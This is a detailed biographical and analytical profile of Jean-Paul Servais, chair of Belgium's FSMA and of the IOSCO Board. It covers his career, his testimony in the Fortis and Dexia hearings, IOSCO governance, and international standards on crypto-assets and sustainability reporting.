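# Jean-Paul Servais: Belgian financial regulator and chair of the IOSCO Board

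## Who is Jean-Paul Servais, and what do the bodies he leads do?

Jean-Paul Servais chairs Belgium's Financial Services and Markets Authority (FSMA), which supervises financial markets, financial products and the conduct of financial firms in Belgium. Since October 2022 he has also chaired the Board of the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the worldwide organisation of securities regulators, and is the first Belgian to do so. His third term as IOSCO chair began in May 2026 and runs to 2028. According to the FSMA's *Re-election of Jean-Paul Servais as Chairman of IOSCO*, he will continue to chair the FSMA until September 2028, when he reaches the age limit. Karel De Bondt, an economist who now runs the FSMA's department for economic affairs and strategic projects, will then succeed him there.

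Some of his other posts come with the FSMA job. The biography in *Upcoming Events*, from ASIFMA, a trade association for financial firms in Asia, lists a seat on the Board of Supervisors of the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which brings together the heads of the EU's national securities regulators. It also lists a seat on the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole. Within IOSCO he chairs the European Regional Committee as well as the Board. Mondo Visione's *IOSCO Elects New Board Leadership* (2026) reports that he attends meetings of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national authorities and standard setters on risks to world finance. Since January 2025 he has also chaired the OECD's Corporate Governance Committee, an international forum on how companies should be run and held to account.

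### Training, teaching and publications

Servais was born in Brussels on 13 September 1963. He earned both his degrees there, a master's in law at the French-speaking Université Libre de Bruxelles (ULB) and a master's in economics and business management at the Dutch-speaking Vrije Universiteit Brussel. The official CV, ESMA's *Jean-Paul Servais*, does not date either degree.

He still teaches at the ULB, in the LL.M. (a postgraduate law degree) in international business law and the specialised master in tax law. An earlier biography in ASIFMA's *Upcoming Events* describes the professorship as part-time. IOSCO (2018) also named him as deputy director of the tax law master, but the newest biography doesn't list that role.

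According to that biography, he has written or co-written more than 500 contributions, mostly on European and international systems of financial supervision. His CV at ESMA lists papers for colloquia and study days alongside articles, so the total probably includes many talks and short pieces.

One of Servais's longer writings, from before his time as a chairman, is a chapter of about fifty pages that he wrote with Catherine Dendauw. It appears in *50 jaar revisoraat* (Balestra, Fulton and colleagues, 2003), the book with which Belgium's Institute of Company Auditors marked its fiftieth anniversary. The chapter describes the High Council for the Economic Professions, a public body that issues opinions and recommendations on the work of auditors and accountants. Servais was then the council's president and Dendauw its scientific adviser.

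The chapter links the Council's development to successive reforms of the auditing profession. In 1972 the Central Economic Council, an advisory body of employers and unions, concluded that the auditors' own Institute, which dated from 1953, had failed to solve the profession's problems. Its members agreed unanimously that an outside body should oversee auditors, but disagreed over whether to create a new one or give the job to the Banking Commission, a predecessor of the authority that Servais later ran. One of two bills in 1982 would have repealed the law behind the Institute, on the ground that a governing body made up only of auditors encourages them to look after their own. The other would have kept the Institute but reformed it, with more emphasis on auditors' independence. Parliament's law of February 1985 kept the Institute and created the Council alongside it. The chapter also discusses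 whether the Council is really a supervisory authority and whether its opinions and recommendations are binding. The question of binding force also arises at IOSCO, on a much larger scale.

His more recent texts are shorter and closer to his current jobs. *Jean-Paul Servais*, his author page at the Belgian finance association Financial Forum, lists the keynote he gave in Brussels on 20 January 2025 on banks and non-bank financial institutions (firms such as investment funds, which lend or invest without taking deposits) from IOSCO's perspective. In another piece, based on a speech for World Investor Week, he argues that Belgium must invest in its population's financial education.

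### Career before April 2007

His earliest dated post was president of the High Council, which he took up in 2000, at 36 or 37, and still held in 2003. By 2006 or so he was deputy chairman of the Banking, Finance and Insurance Commission (CBFA), then Belgium's single financial supervisor, with responsibility for financial information and markets. The source is Powerbase's wiki entry *Commission Bancaire, Financière et des Assurances*, which cites the CBFA's 2006 annual report but gives no starting date for the post. He became the CBFA's chairman on 20 April 2007.

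His portfolio as deputy chairman covered financial information (roughly, what companies must tell investors) and market supervision (watching how trading takes place). These are the core of a securities regulator's work, so he was already specialising in it while his employer also supervised banks and insurers.

His career between university and 2000 is much less clear. The CVs from ESMA and IOSCO list his degrees and the posts he held when they were written, but no employment history. The longer ASIFMA biography covers his international offices and his work at the FSMA. The government notice of 30 March 2007 proposing him as chairman, news.belgium.be's *Commission Bancaire, Financière et des Assurances* (2007), contains nothing about his background either.

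It is unclear from these documents, including his official biographies, whether Servais ever worked in a minister's private office. Several people around him did. Henk Becquaert, whom the same notice proposed for the CBFA's management committee, was on the staff of several ministers from 1994 to 2003, according to Powerbase, and De Bondt has also worked in ministerial offices.

### What a securities regulator does

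A bank supervisor mainly tries to make sure that banks survive, so it checks that they have enough capital to absorb losses and enough cash to meet withdrawals. A securities regulator protects people who buy and sell investments. It checks that a company raising money publishes an accurate prospectus, that listed companies release important news to everyone at once, that nobody trades on inside information or rigs prices, and that firms selling investments deal honestly with their customers.

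When a bank sells its customers a risky bond, the bank supervisor assesses how a default would affect the bank. The securities regulator checks whether the buyers had the facts and whether the bank should have offered them that bond. An investor can still lose everything on a properly described risk without anyone having broken a rule.

Bank supervision and securities regulation sometimes conflict. A supervisor who finds a weakness in a bank may prefer to fix it quietly, for fear of a run on deposits, while a securities regulator tends to want the bank's shareholders to know.

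For several years, a single Belgian regulator, the CBFA, did both jobs. The Banking and Finance Commission became the CBFA on 1 January 2004, when it absorbed the country's insurance supervisor. The CBFA's management committee consisted of the chairman and four to six members, half of them directors of the National Bank of Belgium. The management committee took almost all decisions, but a sanctions committee, which drew on a separate supervisory board, decided on fines. The CBFA was funded entirely by contributions from the firms under its supervision.

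The CBFA became the FSMA on 1 April 2011, according to Ethos Events' *Henk Becquaert*. The National Bank took over supervising the soundness of banks and insurers, while the FSMA kept responsibility for markets, products, conduct and supplementary pensions.

### How IOSCO works

IOSCO, founded in 1983, is a membership organisation of regulators like the FSMA. The FSMA counts 131 authorities in IOSCO, and their territories cover about 95% of the world's securities markets. Under its By-Laws, IOSCO aims to protect investors, keep markets fair, efficient and transparent, and address systemic risks, meaning those that could spread through the financial system.

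Full voting membership, which the By-Laws call "ordinary" membership, is for national securities commissions and similar public bodies. Associate members include supranational regulators and intergovernmental organisations. Stock exchanges, clearing houses and investor protection funds can join as affiliates, but they have no vote in the top committee, which is made up of heads of authorities.

| Part of IOSCO | Who sits on it | What it does |
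| --- | --- | --- |
| Presidents Committee | The heads of all ordinary members, one vote each | Approves resolutions, the work programme and the budget; amends the By-Laws by a two-thirds majority |
| IOSCO Board | About 35 securities regulators, for two-year terms | Governs the organisation, sets standards, admits members, appoints the Secretary General |
| Regional committees | Members from Africa and the Middle East, Asia-Pacific, Europe and the Americas | Discuss regional concerns and feed them to the Board |
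| Growth and Emerging Markets Committee | Regulators of developing markets | Reports to the Board; its chair is automatically a vice-chair of the Board |
| General Secretariat, in Madrid | Staff under the Secretary General | Keeps records, supports the committees, represents IOSCO at meetings |

An authority must sign IOSCO's Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding before it can become an ordinary member. Signatories share information and help each other with investigations. For example, if someone in one country manipulates the price of a share that trades in another, the second country's regulator can ask the first country's regulator for evidence. Servais told The Eurofi Magazine (2026) that more than 130 authorities have signed.

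The Board works by consensus where it can. The preamble introduced in the 1996 reform gave consensus more prominence, according to the explanatory memorandum in IOSCO's *Reformed By-Laws*. If the Board can't reach consensus, it can vote. Half the Board makes a quorum, and a simple majority of those attending is enough, so on a Board of 35 about ten regulators could in theory carry a decision. But under By-Law 83, IOSCO's standards, decisions and documents are not binding and create no legal rights or obligations, so an outvoted regulator could carry on as before.

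A standard therefore has force only once a body with legal authority adopts it, such as a national parliament, a regulator with rule-making powers or, for much of what the FSMA enforces, the European Union. The By-Laws provide no penalty for a member that does nothing to implement a standard. Members can be suspended or excluded only for repeatedly failing to pay their contributions.

Servais presents this as a strength. He told The Eurofi Magazine that IOSCO's standards were non-binding by design, and that because members agree on them by consensus, there is "a clear buy-in" for applying them faithfully, with allowance for local conditions. He also prefers standards that specify a result, such as investor protection, and let each country choose the rules to achieve it. The argument is plausible as far as it goes, because a regulator that helped write a standard, and could have opposed it,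 has less reason to ignore it later.

But this is the chair's own account, and it does not fit easily with By-Law 83. Under that article, taking part in a project does not count as a judgement on a member's current or future rules, and the member remains free to decide on those rules. A regulator can therefore join a consensus at IOSCO without having to act on it at home. In the same interview, Servais called for more attention to consistent implementation. He also described plans for a formal method of assessing how members apply IOSCO's recommendations on crypto-assets, which would be less necessary if agreement reliably led to action.

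### What the chair can and cannot do

The Board's members choose the chair from among themselves for two years at a time. Most of the chair's powers are procedural. The chair calls and runs Board meetings, may invite outsiders to them, and has a casting vote if the Board is tied. He reports on the Board's work to the annual meeting of all members. He also chairs the Presidents Committee between annual meetings, but the head of the host authority normally chairs it at the annual meeting itself.

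His influence over the secretariat probably matters more from day to day. The Secretary General follows the Board's decisions and the chair's guidance, represents IOSCO to other organisations, subject to the chair's review, and needs the chair's approval for the annual report. A chair therefore has several ways to draw attention to a subject, though none amounts to an order.

The chair of IOSCO cannot adopt a standard, admit a member or appoint the Secretary General alone, because those decisions belong to the Board. The budget needs the approval of the Presidents Committee. He cannot stop the Board from meeting, because the Secretary General may also call a meeting after consulting its members. Above all, he has no authority over any national regulator except his own, the FSMA. The FSMA can act against a firm in Belgium under Belgian and European law, but as IOSCO chair he has no such power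 over any firm.

Servais's post at IOSCO also depends partly on his post at the FSMA. The IOSCO appointment is personal, but the Board may elect someone else if a chair loses office in his home authority. Servais's previous FSMA term was due to end in March 2027, in the middle of his current IOSCO term, but an extension to September 2028 removed that problem.

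## What has he done as head of Belgium's financial regulator?

On 30 March 2007 the Belgian government proposed Servais, then deputy chairman, as chairman of the CBFA's management committee, which decided individual cases. The IMF had recommended changes to the CBFA's governance, and the new arrangement separated the chair of the management committee from the chair of the supervisory board. The supervisory board post went to Servais's predecessor, Eddy Wymeersch, who had led the management committee for six years. According to the government's notice, Wymeersch could hold the post until he was 67, and ministers had taken into account that he also chaired CESR, the committee of European securities regulators that preceded ESMA.

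He took office on 20 April. That month Fortis, a Belgian-Dutch banking and insurance group, gave the CBFA its plan to finance the purchase of a large part of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO.

### Fortis and the hearing of October 2008

Eighteen months later, on 8 October 2008, Servais had to explain that purchase to the finance committees of the Chamber and the Senate. Ten days earlier, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had announced that they would put €11 billion into Fortis's banks. When that failed to restore confidence, the Dutch state bought the group's Dutch businesses, and the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to take over Fortis's Belgian bank. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, had also needed €6.4 billion from three governments and some of its shareholders.

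According to Van Biesen and Vandenberghe's (2008) report on the hearing, *Auditions de M. Guy Quaden, gouverneur de la Banque nationale de Belgique*, Servais said that the CBFA watched over the soundness of each bank and the National Bank over the stability of the whole system, while the two monitored banks' cash positions together. A bank's strategy was up to its directors. For the ABN AMRO purchase, the Dutch central bank had to judge whether Fortis was a suitable buyer, because it supervised the bank being bought, and the CBFA had to judge how the deal would affect Fortis.

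Servais defended the CBFA's part in this with figures. Fortis needed €24 billion, and its plan listed share issues, asset sales and other operations worth €23 billion to €28 billion. It also had a €10 billion bridging loan from five European banks and firm commitments of €22 billion from Merrill Lynch. By the end of 2007 it had raised €21 billion. The CBFA had required Fortis to keep its capital at 10% of its risk-weighted assets, compared with an international minimum of 8%, and Fortis had always done so. Servais concluded that nothing at the time had justified stopping the deal.

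In Servais's account, the problems came afterwards. Fortis wrote off nearly €3 billion on investments linked to American subprime mortgages by the end of 2007 and about €1 billion more in the first half of 2008. The European Commission required it to sell some Dutch business, at a loss of about another €1 billion. Servais also complained that the Dutch central bank's step-by-step approach had slowed the integration of ABN AMRO. Lehman Brothers collapsed on 15 September 2008. Fortis's position worsened sharply from 19 September, and by 26 September few banks would lend to it.

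Most of this defence concerns solvency, meaning whether a bank has enough capital to absorb its losses. Fortis failed because it ran short of cash, and Servais had a much weaker defence on that point. The CBFA had received daily reports on Fortis's cash since mid-2007 and had spoken to the bank at least weekly. But Belgium had no required liquidity ratios, and Servais acknowledged that this made the situation hard to assess. Neighbouring countries did have them, so when markets froze, Fortis's Belgian head office had to send cash abroad for its foreign subsidiaries to meet their local rules. Peter Vanvelthoven, a Flemish socialist, said about €105 billion had gone to the Netherlands, including €45 billion from the National Bank. Servais said the CBFA had begun to study whether Belgium's liquidity rules needed changing.

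The stress tests had not helped either. The CBFA and the National Bank had run them since 2004 without finding significant weaknesses. Servais explained that the tests had followed standard international methods, and that a scenario as extreme as what had just happened would have seemed absurd even a few weeks earlier. That is probably true, but the tests were flawed because they left out scenarios that seemed absurd at the time.

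#### What members asked

Several members asked what the CBFA had done between 19 and 26 September, and why the National Bank had apparently heard of the problem only at the end of that week. Servais replied that the large banks reported their cash positions to both institutions every day, and that Fortis had stayed within its internal limits that week.

He had a stronger answer for others who asked why the CBFA had let trading in Fortis shares continue while the price collapsed. A suspension is meant to ensure that everyone has the same information before trading continues, so a falling price alone doesn't justify one. The CBFA and its Dutch counterpart had followed the price in real time and found no precise information that Fortis had and the public lacked, since the governments reached their agreement only overnight from Sunday to Monday. The CBFA had already acted against speculators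 on 19 September, when it banned investors from selling bank shares they had not secured and made them disclose large bets against listed banks.

Robert Van de Velde, of the right-wing Lijst Dedecker, raised the conflict between bank supervision and securities regulation. He said that Servais saw the cash figures every day, that publishing what he knew would have bankrupted Fortis, and that by keeping quiet he had deceived the market. Another member, Vanessa Matz, reminded Servais that he had told the newspaper *Le Soir*, after Fortis announced emergency measures in June, that no Belgian bank had a liquidity or solvency problem.

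Servais maintained that there had been no liquidity problem in June. He argued that splitting the two tasks between separate authorities would only turn the conflict into one between institutions, which might be worse. This is a reasonable point about how supervisors are organised, but it doesn't answer Van de Velde's question about what investors had known. Van Biesen and Vandenberghe also recorded that Van de Velde cited Jean-Louis Duplat, a former head of the regulator, who thought it irresponsible to have allowed such a large purchase then.

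The socialist senator Christiane Vienne found it paradoxical that nothing had been foreseeable and yet the CBFA had applied the same procedures for years. She asked whether it was time to change them. Her party colleague Guy Coëme thought the CBFA cared too little about consumers. Servais apologised to him and to the green member Jean-Marc Nollet if he had seemed only to be pleading his own cause. He offered to ask the supervisory board for an inquiry into how the CBFA had worked. He also conceded that the quarterly reports the CBFA had demanded on complex investments might have deepened the crisis by forcing banks to put falling values on assets that nobody was buying.

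Hans Bonte, another Flemish socialist, asked about ordinary savers. Banks had kept selling products guaranteed by Lehman Brothers until September, and Bonte said Citibank had sold 14 of them, sometimes describing them to customers as savings accounts. He asked whether the CBFA had warned anyone or intervened. In his main reply, Servais described inspections of how banks were applying new European rules on advice to customers, with satisfactory first results, but did not mention Citibank. He said he personally believed only in checks made before a product goes on sale. European law prevented the CBFA from making such checks on some life insurance products that competed directly with investment funds.

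### Dexia and the circular loans

Dexia survived 2008 but had to be broken up in 2011, and the Chamber set up a special committee to find out why. Servais, by then chairman of the FSMA, appeared before the committee for the third time on 12 March 2012. The hearing dealt only with the loans that financed Dexia's 2008 capital increase.

Two of the Belgian shareholders that took part in that rescue were ARCO, a co-operative investment group, and the Holding Communal, through which Belgian municipalities held their Dexia shares. Both had borrowed money for the new shares from Dexia Bank Belgium, a subsidiary of the company they were rescuing. Part of Dexia's new capital therefore came from Dexia itself, and it could absorb losses only as long as the two shareholders could repay their loans. According to Jean Marie Dedecker, a member of the committee, ARCO's finance company got 96% of its income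 from Dexia dividends.

The transcript, Chambre des représentants' *Audition de M. Jean-Paul Servais, président de la FSMA* (2012), traces the CBFA's handling of the loans almost month by month. The CBFA inspected Dexia Bank Belgium on 4 March 2009. On 2 June Servais asked the bank's auditors, Deloitte, for a special report, which arrived on 31 July. Deloitte compared the loans with 17 others that Dexia had made to buyers of shares in unrelated companies and found that they were ordinary transactions on market terms. Dexia's own committees and outside lawyers had reached the same view.

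That classification mattered because the CBFA's 2006 capital rules let it deduct such loans from a bank's capital only if they were out of the ordinary. The CBFA's staff disagreed with Deloitte. In a note of 17 December 2009, they wrote that the loans had artificially strengthened the capital of Dexia and its Belgian bank, and they proposed deducting €550 million. The management committee decided instead to press the two shareholders to find another lender, and meanwhile to write a stricter rule that would automatically classify such loans as out of the ordinary. No other lender had come forward by the time the rule took effect at the end of 2010, and a joint committee of the CBFA and the National Bank acted on 17 January 2011.

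Dirk Van der Maelen, a Flemish socialist, pointed out that this was 27 months after the capital increase. Servais gave three reasons for the delay:

- The CBFA had no power to forbid the loans in advance or to cancel the capital increase. Whether the loans broke company law was a question for the courts.
- Every outside opinion had called the loans ordinary, so a deduction under the old rules could have led to a lawsuit.
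- The sum made little difference. It would have lowered the capital ratio of Dexia Bank Belgium from 13.46% to 12.91%, when the minimum was 4%.

The first is hard to dispute on the law as he described it, and Kristof Waterschoot, a Christian Democrat, agreed that parliament had never given the supervisor such a power. The second is weaker, because the CBFA's staff had proposed the deduction a year before the new rule came in, which suggests they thought the old rule allowed it. The third has the same gap as the defence of Fortis. Dedecker objected that Dexia was short of cash and that its capital ratio was irrelevant, and he compared the CBFA to a doctor who examines the liver of a patient dying of bowel cancer.

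There was also some dispute about what the joint committee had decided. In its letter, the committee said that the existing loans would not be deducted from the bank's core capital before 2014, but would count as an additional capital requirement from the end of 2010. Servais presented this as a full deduction. The effect on the bank's safety margin is much the same, but the committee raised the amount of capital Dexia needed without changing the amount the bank reported.

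Van der Maelen did better on two other points. Servais had said the CBFA learned of the loans in March 2009, but Van der Maelen cited a letter about them from Dexia's management to the CBFA dated 13 November 2008. Servais then accepted that the CBFA had been receiving documents since October 2008 and said the March inspection had provided the remaining information.

The other point concerned a frozen €6 billion credit line from Dexia Bank Belgium to the group's French arm, which Dexia asked to reopen in February 2009. According to Van der Maelen, the CBFA's staff advised against this because the Belgian bank was itself short of cash and might need emergency loans from the National Bank, but the management committee overruled them the same day. He thought the money that then went to France had weakened Belgium's position in the two countries' negotiations over Dexia's break-up. Servais said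 he had come to discuss a different subject and had no documents with him. He denied that anyone had pressured the CBFA, and added that a management committee that always followed its staff would be unnecessary. The acting chair suggested that he reply in writing.

Servais's statements at the two hearings also seem inconsistent. In October 2008 he told parliament that the CBFA certainly had the supervisory tools it needed. In March 2012 he told the Chambre des représentants that in the autumn of 2008 the law had given the CBFA no instrument for dealing with the Dexia loans. He may have been thinking of everyday supervision in the first case and of one unusual transaction in the second, but he gave the first answer within days of that transaction.

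### The reform of 2011

By the time of the second hearing Servais no longer supervised the soundness of banks. The change came in two steps. From late October 2010 the management committees of the CBFA and the National Bank sat together in a committee on systemic risk, under the National Bank's governor. It was this committee that decided on the Dexia loans, at its first meeting. The second step was the creation of the FSMA on 1 April 2011, which left the tasks divided as follows:

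| Task | Before the reform | Since 1 April 2011 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stability of the financial system as a whole | National Bank | National Bank |
| Soundness of individual banks and insurers | CBFA | National Bank |
| Information for investors and supervision of trading | CBFA | FSMA |
| Financial products and firms' conduct towards customers | CBFA | FSMA |
| Supplementary pensions | CBFA | FSMA |

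Specialists call this arrangement "twin peaks", after its two supervisors with different aims. The case for it follows fairly directly from the Fortis affair. A central bank may have to lend to a bank in an emergency, so it needs to know that bank well, and it is simpler if one institution supervises both individual banks and the financial system as a whole. A separate authority responsible only for markets and customers has less reason to withhold bad news about a bank to protect its depositors.

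Servais had defended the single-supervisor model in parliament in 2008. He said that it left fewer gaps and avoided contradictory decisions, that 60% of EU countries had chosen it, and that the size of the rescues in different countries was unrelated to how they organised supervision. He also thought the question of whether the CBFA or the National Bank should supervise banks was out of date, because the crisis had shown the need for supervision at European level. Parliament and the government gave the job to the National Bank anyway, and he stayed on as head of the smaller authority.

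### Financial education and the FSMA's AI tools

The FSMA's best-known programme for the public is Wikifin, which provides financial education. The idea goes back to the CBFA. Van Biesen and Vandenberghe noted that the CBFA's management committee had sent the government a report about a month before the Fortis hearing, proposing a specialised institute for financial education, perhaps in the CBFA's own building. Servais wanted even the youngest to know what a financial product is. The FSMA launched Wikifin in 2013 and added the Wikifin Lab, a centre for school pupils, in 2020.

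Education can't fully protect customers. A customer who believes that a Lehman-backed investment is a savings account, as Bonte described, needs an honest seller more than financial education. Wikifin therefore complements the FSMA's supervision of products and sales but can't replace it.

Some of that supervision now relies on suptech, the software that regulators use in their own work. The FSMA has language models that estimate the risk of misstatements in companies' annual reports. Securities regulators have long checked for misstatements, which takes a great deal of reading. The estimates can help staff decide which reports to examine first, but they don't establish that a company has misled anyone. If a model rates a false report as low-risk, staff could miss it.

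A second tool searches for fraud by web scraping, which means automatically collecting material from large numbers of websites. It has contributed to FSMA warnings about more than 150 fraudulent credit offers. That is a more tangible result, though the number of warnings doesn't show how many people saw one in time. Servais's own opinions on AI in supervision relate as much to his work at IOSCO as to his work at the FSMA.

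### Terms of office

Servais has stayed in office through the end of the CBFA, the Fortis and Dexia inquiries and the regulator's loss of bank supervision. His last full renewal was in 2021. If he stays until De Bondt takes over in September 2028, he will have led the Belgian regulator, under its two names, for more than 21 years.

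## How did he come to chair IOSCO, and what has he done there?

Servais rose through IOSCO's committees. By 2014 he chaired its audit committee, which deals with the organisation's own finances. At the annual meeting in Rio de Janeiro that autumn, the 51 members of the European Regional Committee elected him chairman, and he has held that post since. According to the FSMA, the post also confirmed his seat on the IOSCO Board.

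Servais continued to advance after the crises at Fortis and Dexia. Reporting on the election, Better Finance (2016), an association of European investors, mentioned that he had just won another term at the FSMA despite criticism that he had not anticipated the financial crisis and had failed in supervising Dexia.

He became vice-chair of the Board in Lima on 13 May 2016. Mondo Visione's *Ashley Alder Appointed Chair Of The New IOSCO Board* (2016) reported that he took over the post from Ashley Alder, the head of Hong Kong's securities regulator, who became chair that day. The Board re-elected Servais in Budapest in May 2018 and again on 9 June 2020, and he was a vice-chair for almost six and a half years. He also led a working group on special purpose acquisition companies, which raise money on a stock exchange and then look for a business to buy.

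After the 2018 vote, Servais told the FSMA that his posts gave it significant influence over international standards, which increasingly affected Belgian rules. He also wanted to use the posts to fight the sale of binary options, which are all-or-nothing bets on the price of an asset.

### Posts in accounting, audit and financial innovation

From March 2017 until 2023 he represented IOSCO as chair of the IFRS Foundation's Monitoring Board. The foundation is a non-profit whose accounting standards are compulsory in more than 140 jurisdictions, and its trustees answer to the Monitoring Board, a group of public authorities. While he was chair, the foundation created the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), which writes standards for what companies report about climate change and other sustainability issues. In FSMA's *IFRS Monitoring Board meets in Tokyo*, Servais counted this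 among the important work of his time there.

In January 2021 he also became co-chair of the Monitoring Group, which oversees the bodies that write international audit standards. Mondo Visione's *IOSCO* (2021) names his fellow co-chair as Sagar Teotia, chief accountant of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Their task was to carry out agreed reforms to make audit standard-setting more independent. Servais already knew the subject from his time at Belgium's High Council for the Economic Professions. He left the Monitoring Group in 2023.

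His work on new technology began at ESMA, where he chaired the Financial Innovation Standing Committee from October 2015. The committee follows new financial products and advises ESMA on when to intervene against harmful ones. The FSMA announced his re-election for two more years from October 2017 and said the committee's work included initial coin offerings, in which a project raises money by selling newly created crypto tokens. He had therefore dealt with crypto-assets for several years before IOSCO wrote standards for them. He also chaired ESMA's committee on investor protection.

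### Three elections

The new IOSCO Board appointed Servais as chair at its first meeting, in Marrakech on 19 October 2022, as Alder's third and last term had ended. IOSCO (2022) reported that Servais had set out an agenda on sustainable finance, crypto-assets and financial stability, and called for more coordination between standard setters. The FSMA's announcement promised closer ties with the FSB.

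The Board re-elected him in Athens in May 2024. In FSMA's *Jean-Paul Servais re-elected Chairman of IOSCO*, he said that IOSCO had achieved its objectives on sustainability reporting and crypto-assets, and that his second term would need to focus on putting the new standards into practice. Board members voted online on 13 May 2026 to give him a third term.

On 1 January 2025, Servais succeeded Masato Kanda, a former Japanese vice-minister of finance, as chair of the OECD's Corporate Governance Committee. The committee oversees the OECD's work on corporate governance, corporate finance and state-owned companies, and monitors how countries apply the G20/OECD Principles of Corporate Governance. His initial appointment was for one year and could be renewed.

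### The crypto-asset recommendations

A crypto company may run a market, trade on it for its own account and hold customers' assets at the same time, which gives it many opportunities to put its own interests first. In 2023 IOSCO adopted 18 recommendations for regulating such companies, and its Fintech Task Force oversaw the work. Their basic principle is that the same activity with the same risk should face the same regulation, or at least regulation with the same result. That year IOSCO also adopted a separate set for decentralised finance, in which software does much of the work of a bank or broker.

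In December 2023 the Board approved a plan for monitoring what members did with the recommendations. IOSCO first took stock internally in 2024. It then ran a pilot review of ten of the 18 recommendations in 20 jurisdictions and published the results on 16 October 2025, the same day as the FSB's review of its own crypto framework. For nine of the ten, IOSCO (2025) counted how many jurisdictions had the relevant rules in force:

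| Subject of the recommendation | Jurisdictions with rules in force, out of 20 |
| --- | --- |
| Keeping customers' money and assets separate | 14 |
| Regular, independently verified checks on customers' assets | 14 |
| Fraud and market abuse | 12 |
| Safekeeping of assets in general | 12 |
| Securing customers' money and assets | 12 |
| Disclosure of a firm's role and trading conflicts | 11 |
| Disclosure of how a firm holds customers' assets | 11 |
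| Governance and conflicts of interest | 10 |
| Suitability checks and disclosure for retail customers | 8 |

These numbers probably overstate progress across IOSCO's membership as a whole. The reviewers chose jurisdictions where regulators had already licensed or registered crypto firms, so countries that had not yet regulated them were unlikely to be in the sample. Some of the rules also came from older legislation that countries had extended to crypto-assets, so it's hard to tell how much of the progress was due to IOSCO. The lowest score was for retail customers, the people a securities regulator most needs to protect.

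The tenth recommendation concerns cooperation between regulators. All 20 jurisdictions had signed IOSCO's memorandum on sharing information, and 19 had other agreements, but they had rarely used any of them for crypto-assets. Some reported legal barriers. The memorandum is also mainly an enforcement tool, and is less useful to a regulator deciding whether to license a company that operates worldwide.

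Servais was upbeat about the review and said in IOSCO's press release (2025) that the report showed global standard setters could provide principles-based solutions. Laurent van Burik of Luxembourg's regulator, who co-chaired the review, placed more emphasis on the work still to be done as business models and risks changed.

IOSCO's *2026 Work Program* (2026) provides for regular reviews. In *The Role of International Regulators*, Servais (2024) said that the International Monetary Fund had begun to use the crypto recommendations when assessing countries' financial systems. An IMF assessment doesn't bind a government either, but a finance ministry may find it harder to ignore.

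### Sustainability reporting

On 25 July 2023, IOSCO announced that it had endorsed the first two sustainability standards from the ISSB, a separate body it had worked with for two years. The ISSB had issued them on 26 June. IFRS S1 covers the sustainability risks and opportunities that a company should disclose to investors, and IFRS S2 covers climate, including greenhouse gas emissions.

Servais called the endorsement "on time, unanimous, and unconditional", according to Sustainable Investor's *IOSCO* (2023). But IOSCO (2023) only called on its members to consider ways in which they might "adopt, apply or otherwise be informed by" the standards. A regulator that considered them and then did nothing would have complied.

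IOSCO described its assessment as independent, and the decision belonged to the whole IOSCO Board. But Servais had only recently stopped chairing the Monitoring Board, which oversees the IFRS Foundation but doesn't write standards, and he was proud of the ISSB's creation.

IOSCO had a good precedent for a mild request. In 2000 it endorsed the foundation's accounting standards, which countries then widely adopted. This time it also offered practical help through training and a partnership with the World Bank. In December 2024 it launched a support network whose first members came from 31 emerging-market jurisdictions, according to the IFRS Foundation's *IOSCO GEM launches support network ISSB Standards* (2024).

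The number of countries that have taken up the standards depends on what one counts. The IFRS Foundation (2025) counted 36 jurisdictions in June 2025, including some that were still finalising their plans. IPE, a publication for pension investors, reported at the time that only 14 had taken binding decisions to adopt both standards. S&P Global's *Where does the world stand on ISSB adoption?* (2026) counted 35 jurisdictions that had adopted them by 22 July 2026, on a voluntary or compulsory basis, and another 11 that planned to.

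In a public conversation at Eurofi, a forum on European financial regulation, Servais said that 60 jurisdictions had implemented the standards. S&P Global later counted 46, including all planned adoptions. Servais may have been counting every country that had made some use of the standards, but "implemented" is too strong a word for that.

Some large markets have since pulled back. The EU, which has its own reporting standards, sharply reduced the number of companies that must report. On 29 May 2026 the SEC proposed rescinding US climate disclosure rules that had never taken effect. One of its commissioners, Mark Uyeda, had become a vice-chair of the IOSCO Board just over two weeks earlier. In June Brazil's securities regulator dropped its plan to make reporting compulsory for listed companies, which may now opt out if they explain why.

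The Brazilian regulator and the SEC both belonged to the Board that unanimously endorsed the ISSB standards in 2023. Neither has broken a promise, but the endorsement was a poor predictor of what members would do three years later.

Some countries are still expanding their reporting rules. Bangladesh has adopted both standards, and South Korea has decided to make more companies report than it first planned. But IOSCO itself seems to have moved on to other subjects. Its 2025 programme still had a heading for risks in sustainable finance, while the 2026 programme doesn't mention sustainable finance.

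### The case for compatible rules

Servais thinks such differences matter less than they seem to. He told The Eurofi Magazine in 2026 that regulators should aim for outcomes that are "compatible, even if not identical". In his view, cooperation depends on shared objectives and on systems that work together in practice. But he also thinks that if countries' rules for organising markets differ too much, trading splits into smaller pools, prices become less informative and companies pay more to raise money.

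He therefore wants a minimum of consistency. Investors everywhere should get reliable information they can use to make decisions. Regulators should treat similar risks alike and maintain basic safeguards on governance, risk management and conflicts of interest.

The history he cites gives this some support. In his 2024 speech, Servais pointed out that IOSCO's principles on financial benchmarks had inspired legislation in the EU and Britain, and that its work on credit rating agencies had followed a similar pattern. But both cases followed scandals or crises that gave legislators strong reasons of their own to act, and sustainability reporting has had no comparable shock.

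His best evidence comes from enforcement, where requests for help under IOSCO's memorandum rose from 56 in 2003 to 6,198 in 2023. Part of the increase must reflect the growing number of signatories, but regulators would hardly send thousands of requests a year if they got nothing back. IOSCO is also stricter here than usual, because an authority has to meet the memorandum's requirements before it can sign.

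Servais accepts that his approach has limits. In the same 2026 interview, he said that cooperation ultimately relies on mutual trust, robust enforcement and sustained engagement. One country can accept another's different rules only if it trusts the other's supervisors and believes that they intend to apply what they agreed, and IOSCO can't create that confidence by writing a standard.

Published criticism of the voluntary approach is mostly indirect. The FSB (2025) warned in the review of its own crypto framework that uneven implementation creates opportunities for regulatory arbitrage, where companies move to wherever the rules are loosest. The law firm Linklaters concluded from the FSB and IOSCO reviews, in *FSB and IOSCO review crypto regulation around the world*, that implementation was still fragmented and inconsistent. Neither blamed this on the standards being voluntary. Erkki Liikanen,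 chairman of the IFRS Foundation, came closer to doing so at the launch of the ISSB endorsement, when he said that voluntary standards and frameworks had confused investors and companies. He meant older sustainability reporting, but the same could happen again if each country adopts a different part of the ISSB's standards.

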